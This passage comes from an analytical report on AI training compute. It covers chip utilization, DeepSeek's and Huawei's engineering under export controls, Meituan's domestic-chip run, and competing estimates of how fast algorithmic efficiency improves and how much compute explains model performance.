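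METR's finding counts against the strictest version of the second model. In that version, labour can't replace experiments at all, so AI assistance could have nearly doubled Anthropic's pace only if the company had been short of researchers rather than chips. The evidence from OpenAI is harder to interpret. Experiments per researcher who runs them reached a record in August, but agent use and the company's compute had both grown, so either could be the cause. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" and thinks it may matter more as agents remove other obstacles. Davidson is probably right that researchers can learn a lot from tests well below full size, but those tests still have to grow somewhat as models do.

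Even a high elasticity would help a chip-poor lab less than it seems to, because the lab can add labour by hiring people but needs chips to add it by running agents. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that labs with more compute could widen their lead by running more agents, even if the ratio of their chips to their rivals' stayed the same. Epoch thought the effect at the time was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". METR's estimate suggests that it has since become much larger, at least at Anthropic.

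### Efficiency that chips paid for

Labs need chips to run the experiments that make training more efficient, so a model's algorithmic efficiency depends on chips as well as researchers. If two labs have equally good staff but one has ten times the experiment compute, Cotra's formula implies that its methods improve about 3.2 times as fast. If efficiency grows 1.5-fold in a year at the lab with less compute, it grows 3.6-fold at the lab with more, which ends the year 2.4 times as efficient as the other. Someone comparing their models would attribute this gap to algorithms, even though the labs differed only in their chips.

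Labs learn from each other, which narrows the real gaps between them and makes it harder to separate the effects of efficiency from those of chip stocks. Epoch AI points out that a competitor that knows what worked can reproduce it for a fraction of the original cost, since it doesn't have to pay for the failed experiments. Some of a poor lab's efficiency therefore comes from experiments run on a rich lab's chips. Nobody can tell from V3's low chip-hours how much of the saving came from DeepSeek's own experiments.

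A lab that lost most of its chips tomorrow would keep every method it had already found, so its measured algorithmic efficiency wouldn't change at first. The loss would affect only later models, because the lab would find new methods more slowly.

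## How much more can engineers get from the same chips?

A lab that can't get more chips can try to get more work out of the ones it has. Training typically runs at an MFU of 30 to 50%, so half or more of a chip's peak arithmetic capacity goes unused. Meta, DeepSeek and Huawei have all published accounts of what caused the loss and how much of it they recovered.

### Where the arithmetic goes

No lab could reach 100% of a chip's peak speed. *Deep Ignorance* cites a practical maximum for the H100 of 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, about 80% of the 16-bit peak, when multiplying large matrices, the task it does best. Training also includes steps that do very little arithmetic on each number, and during those the chip is mostly idle while data arrives from memory.

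Running short of memory also slows training, because engineers then have to discard intermediate results and recalculate them for the backward pass. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, found that recalculating the results of every layer in a mixture-of-experts model cut peak memory use by about a quarter but slowed training by about a fifth.

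Chips also spend time waiting for data from other chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts a token needs are usually on other chips, so at every layer the chips send tokens out and collect the results. The chips also have to store and update every expert. Tao and colleagues saw throughput fall on their older software as they added experts, even though the useful work per token barely changed. They also found that computing while data is travelling can lose time overall, because the two jobs both use the same chip and can slow each other down by more than the overlap saves.

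Large models don't fit on one chip, so engineers often split the layers into stages on different chips and pass small batches of text through them like cars on an assembly line. The chips running the last stage are idle at the start of each training step, and those running the first are idle while the rest finish. DeepSeek's engineers measured 2.06 seconds of this idle time in a 19.9-second step for V3 (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*).

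Failures are the last big loss. The chips in a run work in lockstep, so a fault in one can stop thousands, and engineers must restart from the last saved copy of the model. Meta's OPT-175B lost 56% of its total time to failures, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, in 54 days of training a later Meta model on about 16,000 H100s, but Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Engineers can't repeat most of that gain, because going from 90% to 100% would add only 11% more useful training time.

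Bigger clusters make even 90% harder to maintain. *TrainMover* (2024) reports an average of 2.7 hours between failures in the Llama 3 run. With the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every 26 minutes.

### What DeepSeek changed for V3

To comply with US export rules, Nvidia slowed the links between H800 chips in a server to 400 gigabytes a second, from 900 on the H100, but didn't slow the arithmetic used for AI. DeepSeek, which used H800s, therefore had to deal with slower links as well as the problems that H100 owners also face.

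The slow links hurt V3 badly because its experts were spread over many servers. Without a remedy, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe, which pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another, so that one can compute while the other communicates. It also feeds batches in from both ends of the pipeline, which shortens the idle time at the start and finish. But DeepSeek had to keep two copies of the parameters and use 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. Lyons (2025), in *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*, singles out the waste of those units among DeepSeek's complaints about the hardware.

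DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. V3 sends each token to eight of the 256 experts in a layer, and those eight could sit on eight different servers. Links between servers carried about 50 gigabytes a second per chip, compared with 160 gigabytes a second in practice inside a server. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network once for each server, and the fast links then pass it to all its selected experts there. This halves the worst-case traffic between servers but restricts which experts can be selected for each token.

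DeepSeek switched most of the arithmetic from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to address a limit that the H800 shares with the H100, the speed of arithmetic. When an H800 adds up a long series of 8-bit products, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total, and in one of DeepSeek's tests this caused rounding errors of nearly 2%. To reduce these errors, DeepSeek moved the total into 32-bit storage after every 128 products. It also gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that one unusually large value wouldn't reduce the precision of all the others. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

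The last remedy saves memory. When a model writes, it stores information about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the text again. V3 stores a compressed version that takes 70 kilobytes per token, while Llama 3.1 405B needs 516. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. This mainly helps with serving users and generating attempts for reinforcement learning, so it did little to reduce the cost of pretraining.

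Only DualPipe and the limit on servers made up for chip capabilities that the export rules had removed. An American lab with unrestricted H100s could gain just as much from 8-bit training and compressed memory, and DeepSeek published the methods and much of the code.

### How busy V3's chips were

V3's pretraining took 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of six. Dividing that by DeepSeek's reported chip-hours gives the MFU:

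2.664 million chip-hours × 3,600 = 9.59 × 10⁹ chip-seconds

3.29 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.59 × 10⁹ = 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the 16-bit peak

Epoch AI's figure of 46% for the same run assumes a lower peak speed for the H800 than DeepSeek uses. Zhao and colleagues report 38.9%, because they count 250 billion operations per token where the rule of six gives 222 billion. They get 43.7% by also counting attention calculations that the model doesn't need. A difference of a few points between two labs may therefore only reflect how each one calculates the figure.

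The chip-hour total also appears to be calculated. DeepSeek says each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and at that rate 14.8 trillion tokens would take exactly the reported 2.664 million. The rate also matches the speed Zhao and colleagues measured during normal training. The total seems to leave out any time lost to failures, though that was probably small on 2,048 chips.

Meta reported an MFU of 38 to 43% for Llama 3, in 16-bit arithmetic on H100s with full-speed links. V3's chips therefore did about as much useful work per hour as Llama's, or slightly less, even though DeepSeek used a faster number format. V3 took about one-eleventh as many chip-hours as Llama 3.1 405B almost entirely because it needs far less arithmetic per token, not because DeepSeek got more work from each chip. The engineering still mattered, since a mixture-of-experts model can easily run at half that utilization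 on poorly suited software.

MFU has if anything fallen since then. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for ordinary pretraining on B300s and 13.7% for the stage with very long texts. Tao and colleagues reached 858 trillion useful operations a second on a B300, which is 38% of its 16-bit peak but only about 19% of its peak for the 8-bit numbers they used. Each chip still did about twice as much useful work as one of DeepSeek's H800s. Nvidia reports 1,648 trillion per GB300, roughly four times what DeepSeek got from the H800, in a benchmark that trains V3's design on 256 chips. But Nvidia doesn't state the number format, and a tuned benchmark avoids many of the problems of a run lasting months.

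### The ceiling

If a lab's MFU is 40%, perfect engineering would make its chips 2.5 times as productive, the maximum possible in the same number format. Matrix multiplication has a practical limit of 80%, so the most the lab could gain in practice is a factor of two.

Training with shorter numbers can get more from the same chips, but each halving of the number of bits normally at most doubles the speed of the arithmetic. It doesn't speed up everything else equally. Suppose a lab's chips spend 80% of their time on arithmetic that can move to 8-bit numbers. Doubling the speed of that part makes the whole run 1.67 times as fast. Researchers are now testing 4-bit pretraining, which leaves little room for further halving. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), for example, tests it on a model with 8 billion parameters. Such training needs chips with 4-bit circuits, which the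 H800 lacks.

The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. A lab whose computing power grew at that rate would match each of these gains within two years without improving its engineering.

| Change, starting from 16-bit training at 40% MFU | Most it could give | Time for chip growth to match it |
|---|---|---|
| MFU rises to 56%, as in *Deep Ignorance* | 1.4 times | 3 months |
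| MFU rises to 80% | 2 times | 7 months |
| MFU rises to 100% | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| 100% MFU and 8-bit numbers | 5 times | 16 months |
| 100% MFU and 4-bit numbers | 10 times | 23 months |

The last three rows are out of reach in practice. The lab with more chips can make the same engineering improvements, so they close a gap only until it does.

Engineers can usually gain more when utilization starts low. *InfraRSI* (2026), which describes an AI system for tuning training software, reports raising average MFU from 17.4% to 30.0% across four training jobs, a 1.7-fold increase. New chips also leave room for improvement, because software takes time to catch up with them. Nvidia says that better software alone made the same GB300s 1.5 times as fast in six months. Labs can keep making gains of this kind as long as they can buy each new generation of chips, and export controls try to prevent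 those purchases.

Zhao and colleagues designed the network for DeepSeek's cluster to take up to 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". Filling the network would have given DeepSeek eight times the chips, which would have increased its computing power more than perfect utilization and 8-bit numbers combined.

### Training on Huawei's chips

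Huawei faced many of the same problems on its own hardware and solved them in similar ways. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, on about 6,000 Ascend 910B chips. Huawei first simulated about 10,000 model shapes to find one that suited the chip. It then overlapped communication with computation, recalculated only selected intermediate results, and reduced delays in sending instructions from ordinary processors to the AI chips. Pipeline idle time fell from 19% to 10.5%, almost the same as V3's. MFU rose from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips to 30.0% on 6,000.

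Comparing that 30% with V3's 35% probably makes the Ascend look better than it should. Huawei also reports a speed of 1.46 million tokens a second, or about 243 per chip. By the rule of six, this is 57 trillion operations a second per chip, less than a fifth of the 910B's 16-bit peak, so Huawei's 30% must include much work that the rule leaves out. Tokens per second per chip is a fairer measure, because the two models are about the same size. DeepSeek's H800s each processed about 1,540 tokens a second, roughly six times as many as Huawei's chips. Part of the gap comes from 8-bit training, which DeepSeek used and Huawei's older chips don't support in the same form. Huawei has improved its software since, and *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a further 35% relative rise in MFU with a smaller model that needs less communication.

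On 30 June 2026 Meituan released LongCat-2.0, the model behind its claim about 50,000 Chinese chips. Meituan said it had trained the model from scratch, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model yet to complete its full training on Chinese chips. LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. That works out to about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the total for DeepSeek's V3 and close to the total for its V4-Pro.

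Meituan didn't name the chip it used. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that it is widely believed to be in the class of Huawei's 910C. Tech Buzz China makes a better case for the older 910B or something like it, because Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. The 910B has 64 gigabytes, while the 910C has 128.

Meituan also didn't publish the run's MFU, its length or the time it lost to failures. XYZ Labs repeats claims of a 1.5-fold rise in MFU and a 70% drop in daily failures, but neither means much without a starting point. Tech Buzz China estimates that the run took 33 days, assuming the 30% MFU that Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra and allowing for lost time. This may be too short. At the token speed Huawei measured, adjusted for LongCat's size, 50,000 chips would need 41 days even with no failures. If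 they made progress only 75% of the time, the top of Tech Buzz China's range, they would need about 55 days. However, Meituan could have used its chips more efficiently than Huawei had a year earlier, and Tech Buzz China says its estimate of 1.7 million chip-days fits Meituan's own report.

Meituan's account is plausible whatever the exact length, and makes it hard to argue that Chinese chips can't pretrain a large model. But they need much more chip time. At V3's speed, H800s would have done the same arithmetic in about 8 million chip-hours, a fifth of Tech Buzz China's estimate for LongCat.

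### How many Ascends equal one GB300?

DeepSeek's Liang reportedly told investors that four Huawei chips were equivalent to one of Nvidia's latest. Tech Buzz China considers that ratio reasonable for serving users but much too generous to Huawei for training.

| Comparison | Ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 to Ascend 950DT, memory size and speed | 2 to 1 | Specifications |
| GB300 to Ascend 950DT, arithmetic | 5 to 1 | Specifications |
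| GB300 to Ascend, serving users | 3–5 to 1 | Modelled |
| GB300 to Ascend 910C or 950DT, training | 8–10 to 1 | Modelled |
| H800 to Ascend 910B, training similar models | 6 to 1 | Calculated from each developer's measured speed |

Memory speed often limits serving, and Huawei's gap is smallest in memory. The ratio for serving therefore falls between the ratios for memory and arithmetic. Many groups of chips can also serve users independently, so a fault in one needn't stop the others.

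Training depends more on arithmetic, so the Ascend starts at a five-to-one disadvantage. Thousands of chips also have to exchange updates at every step, and any slow link or failure delays all of them. For the gap to widen to eight or ten to one, the Nvidia cluster has to turn 1.6 to 2 times as large a share of its peak performance into useful work as the Ascend cluster does. That is as much an assumption about future systems as a finding. Nobody has published a test of the same model trained on large clusters of both chips.

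Measured speeds give a similar result. If a GB300 does four times the work of an H800, as Nvidia's benchmark suggests, and an H800 does six times the work of Huawei's older 910B, then a GB300 does about 24 times the work of a 910B. A 910C has a little over twice the arithmetic capacity of a 910B, so the GB300's advantage over it is about 11 to 1. That ratio is slightly above the modelled range, but it probably overstates the current gap because it compares Nvidia's best benchmark with Huawei's software from early 2025.

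In Tech Buzz China's model, a run the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, with a range from 33 to 146, and around five days on the same number of GB300s. Reinforcement learning would narrow the difference, because most of its work is generating text. A lab with both kinds of chip has good reason to use the Ascends for serving and reinforcement learning and save the Nvidia chips for pretraining. Six days before LongCat's release, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) similarly guessed in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that Chinese labs often used domestic chips for inference but rarely for pretraining large models.

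## How fast does algorithmic efficiency improve, and does it depend on scale?

Better engineering can at most roughly double the useful work a chip does in a given number format. Gains from better architectures, data and training methods have no known limit, and published estimates of their pace range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold per year. Much of that spread comes from researchers measuring different things, and some comes from methods whose benefit depends on how much compute a lab has.

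### The gain as a function of compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the compute-equivalent gain as a function of scale, f(C):

method B with compute C ÷ f(C) performs as well as method A with compute C

If f is 3 at every scale, B always needs a third of the compute. But f can also grow with C. For example, it might be 3 when C is 10¹⁶ FLOP and rise tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in C.

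| Method A's compute | B's compute if f is always 3 | B's compute if f grows |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ (f = 3) |
| 10²⁰ | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ (f = 30) |
| 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²¹ (f = 300) |

A lab that tested both kinds of method at 10¹⁶ FLOP would measure a threefold gain from each. It would need to run tests with much more compute to find out that one of them gives a 300-fold gain at 10²⁴ FLOP.

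A growing f also distorts estimates of yearly progress. If every lab switched to method B in 2018 and then invented nothing, B's lead over A would still widen as training runs got bigger, so anyone measuring progress against A would find steady improvement even though the algorithms hadn't changed.

### The 2024 baseline

Many forecasts start from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to three. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain for the period at about 22,000-fold.

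In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho has since described a serious weakness of the study. Its statistical model assumed all labs were equally good at any given date, when some clearly had better methods and data. Parker Whitfill, co-author of the study of researchers and compute at four labs, argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction. The true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one. A recalculation with newer data also widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

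### Small models explain little of it

To find which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth of V3's active parameters, and swapped its components one at a time for older versions. No single component improved efficiency by as much as a factor of two. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving a normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range. A better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44.

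The gains also overlapped. Four of the changes would have given a combined gain of 3.55x if their effects multiplied, but the team measured 1.33x. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because the engine doesn't suit the other parts. The test would then exaggerate how much engines had improved.

The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before the Transformer. At this scale the whole gain was only 7.9-fold. Including other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises it to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 to explain.

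### Two changes that pay off at scale

The team's explanation is that the biggest gains grow with compute. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. For both, the error above an unavoidable minimum fell as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer is therefore proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage by about 10^0.39, or 2.4.

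The measurements fit this. The Transformer's advantage grew from a factor of 7.9 at one level of error to 29 at a lower one, and extrapolating the curves gives about 77 at 2017 compute levels. A Transformer without the later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of a Transformer with them, so the refinements improve efficiency by nearly the same factor at any scale.

The second change corrected a mistake in the 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, who advised labs to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. With a hundred times the compute, a lab following their advice would use 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that parameters and text should grow about equally. Correcting the mistake saved little compute in small runs and more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated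 this gain from published formulas, without testing it, and assumed that labs had followed the old advice.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute levels |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Correct balance of parameters and text | 3.7 |
| Everything else, including 2 for mixture-of-experts | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

Because gains multiply, the team measured shares on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the first two rows make up 88% of the total. The total gain equals 2.1-fold a year. On the same eleven-year basis, the 2024 study's 22,000-fold gain equals 2.5-fold a year, so the annual rates are closer together than the totals.

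The weak point is the extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the table is for 1.3 × 10²², more than 100,000 times as much. With the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, narrowing the gap between the two exponents by 25% lowers the total to 485, and widening it by 25% raises the total to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper had a total of 6,930. Few researchers have tried to scale up LSTMs, and better tuning might close part of the gap. The same two changes account for most of the gain in all of the team's variations, but the estimate of its size could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

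Josephson and his colleagues found a similar pattern. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5x on their small model, while they estimated that the Transformer's gain at large scale was 10x to 50x. One of the three, FlashAttention, mainly reduces memory traffic, so it belongs under infrastructure efficiency.

### Mixture-of-experts designs

The twofold gain for mixture-of-experts designs was a cautious estimate from older experiments. Newer experiments suggest the gain is larger and grows with scale. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group to compare these designs with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The gain rose as the share of active experts fell, and for a given design it rose with the compute budget. For a model that activates 3.1% of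 its experts, their formula predicts a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP.

They checked the prediction with one pair of models. The mixture-of-experts model had 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and the dense model had 6.1 billion. After training on the same trillion tokens, the mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites another paper that estimates a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. Both papers find that the gain grows with scale, but their estimates of its size differ widely.

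V3 activates a similar share of its experts. If the formula holds at V3's much larger scale, this design explains most of the elevenfold gap in chip-hours between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Hardly any of the 3,360 would then be independent of scale, since everything else in the last row of gains comes to about 1.3.

### Progress at fixed compute

Forethought used Gundlach and colleagues' earlier figures to estimate how fast efficiency would have improved if training runs had stopped growing. With compute rising as it did from 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every seven months. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled every 13 months, or grown 1.9-fold a year, and nearly all of that gain came from the Transformer.

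The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to dense Transformers, because the gain over those is a constant factor of two.

Progress might continue even if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that labs may have found methods that favour large runs because they were scaling up. Researchers with a fixed budget might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

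### How much comes from data

Gains in algorithmic efficiency include those from better training data, and Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that data accounted for most of them. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this. They took a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the 2025 data gave a gain of 12 over the 2019 data, and the 2025 recipe gave a gain of 3.7 over the 2019 recipe.

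Multiplying those gains would give 44-fold, but the two improvements together gave only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The authors call the two effects mostly independent, which is hard to reconcile with a joint gain a third of the product. They also warn that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. If so, data gains shrink with scale while architecture gains grow, and their relative contributions could be quite different at the frontier. The experiment also left out synthetic data, which is text that models generate for training other models.

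### Estimates from newer models

Reinforcement learning makes recent models better at solving problems without making them better at predicting text, so newer estimates use benchmark scores instead of prediction error.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

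capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. This gave a k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e to the power 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about six, each year.

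The figure of six depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give 4, the Llama 3.1 models give 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Including distilled models, which the main estimate leaves out, changes the central figure only to 5. The formula also assumes that gains are the same at every scale, because the team didn't have enough data to test this.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute to date. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was about 60-fold a year.

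A critic objected that inefficient models drove the result, especially Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. The critic argued that their developers had used enormous compute to make up for weaker methods, so the next lab to reach the same score would look very efficient by comparison. Scher reran the analysis without both models. The median decline stayed at 16-fold a year, and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. Levels where neither model appeared also showed declines of 16- to 26-fold a year. The critic accepted that the objection was wrong as stated but still thought the method was unreliable, because its results for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year.

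The method has other biases. It picks the model with the lowest training compute at each capability level, so underestimating one model's compute can set the trend, while overestimating it usually has no effect. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, which the training figures leave out. Scher and the critic still agreed that the compute needed to match an existing capability level falls faster than threefold a year. For one level, Scher forecast a 20-fold decline over the following year, and the critic forecast about 13-fold.

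Ho's current best guess, as reported by Epoch AI, is that the efficiency of all training, including the reinforcement learning phase, improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He is uneasy about this estimate because V3 came almost six years after GPT-2, so a steady tenfold rate would make V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although their designs are fairly similar. He thinks better data and gains that grow with scale both help explain the figure, but he isn't sure they explain all of it.

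### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks the usual estimates of algorithmic progress are much too high for what most people mean by an algorithm. Excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He attributes most of the 2024 study's rate to the growing benefit of one change, the switch to Transformers.

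He also suspects double counting in Amodei's guess of fourfold a year. Suppose a lab with an MFU of 60% buys more chips, and communication delays cut its MFU to 40%. If its engineers then get it back to 60%, the lab might count that as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. But an estimate of compute growth that assumes the new chips run at 60% already includes that gain.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He splits the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better algorithms, 2.5 for better engineering and 8 for better data. Algorithms and data together account for a 40-fold saving over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. He chose the factors to see whether his account could fit, so they aren't measurements.

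Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, and he raised his estimate from between three- and fivefold to less than tenfold after readers objected. One reader listed techniques in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models that Gundlach and colleagues had never tested. A member of that team replied that their study stopped in mid-2023 and didn't cover those techniques. Another reader pointed out that the 2024 study included models from different years with similar compute, which should in principle separate the effect of new methods from that of growing scale. But compute and time rose together so closely that the separation is very noisy. Byrnes's low figure is plausible for architecture and optimizers, but it leaves out the data and reinforcement learning that account for much of the recent improvement.

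### Which number answers which question

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 1.3 | Core learning algorithm since 2018, without the Transformer |
| Patel and Han | 1.6 | Pretraining recipes and data, at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Known pretraining inventions, as compute grew |
| The 2024 study | 2.7 | Pretraining as a whole, as compute grew |
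| Ho and colleagues | 6 | Benchmark scores of the most capable models |
| Epoch AI | 10 | All training, as a best guess |
| Scher | 16–60 | Cheapest model at a level already reached |

For a lab whose training runs can't grow, the best guide is the two estimates at fixed compute, which find that efficiency improves by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9 a year. Both leave out reinforcement learning. Another estimate that Epoch AI cites is that the first reasoning models brought a one-time efficiency gain of roughly tenfold on science and mathematics benchmarks, but used more compute for inference.

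The range is about 3 to 10 for effective compute at the frontier, where training runs have been growing. The lower end covers pretraining alone, and part of the gain would disappear if runs stopped growing.

Scher's rate indicates how soon someone can match today's models with less compute. It can be much faster than progress at the frontier, partly because later developers can distil from stronger models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise finds the largest savings at modest levels of capability, up to 8,000-fold over the period it studies.

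The distinction matters for rules that cap the size of training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a single range for how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls, from 3- to 60-fold a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years at the threefold rate, or in just over one year at the 60-fold rate. But the faster rate comes from a period when developers could distil from ever stronger models. If every lab obeyed a cap, nobody could train a much stronger model to distil from, so the compute needed would probably fall more slowly.

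## How much of the difference between models does compute explain?

Estimates of yearly progress compare newer models with older ones, but the argument about chips also depends on whether the labs with the best models have better methods or just bigger training runs. Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT tried to separate these two explanations in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (February 2026). They concluded that training compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier but only about a third of the variation across all models. Both results come from the same regression, but the frontier result is much less reliable.

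### The regression

The data cover 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, nearly all of them without the long reasoning phase that o1 introduced. Mertens and colleagues took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and adjusted it so that random guessing counts as zero. They worked out training compute with the rule of six and fitted this equation:

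log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)). They are zero at 50%, and they stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 10% only to 20% and a score of 90% only to 95%. The true increase in log-odds could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2, which would raise a score of 50% to between 60% and 77%.

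The period term measures progress that all developers share. It has one value for models released up to September 2023, another for the next nine months and a third for the rest. With compute and developer held equal, log-odds were 0.69 higher in the last period than in the first, and all of that gain came between the first period and the second. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so the gain is equivalent to using 10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79), or 7.5, times the compute.

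The developer term, or "secret sauce", gives each of ten large developers one fixed value for the whole period, measured against a group of small developers. This value covers anything a company does consistently better or worse than others, including its choice of data. The remainder is the difference between a model's actual score and the score predicted from its compute, date and developer.

### A third of the variation, or nearly all of it

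Mertens and colleagues divided up the variation across all 809 models by adding the terms to the regression in every possible order and averaging how much each one improved the fit. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation, developers for 14% and shared progress for about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models.

Some of that 47% comes from the makeup of the sample. Many entries are open models that someone trained a little further and uploaded again, and 770 models trace back to 211 base models. Each version is usually assigned its base model's training token count, so two versions of the same base have the same compute figure, and compute can't explain differences in their scores. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45%.

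The frontier result comes from comparing Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had the highest score in the first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had the highest in the last. The table splits the rise between them into the terms of the equation. It does the same for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%, starting with Google's Flan-UL2 and ending with Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
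|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Single model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |

In these data, GPT-4.5 had about 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2, enough to account for more than its entire gain in score. Shared progress contributed much less, equivalent to 7.5 times the compute. The smaller models scored almost the same with a fiftieth of the compute because better methods, half of them shared and half specific to Nvidia, compensated for the reduction.

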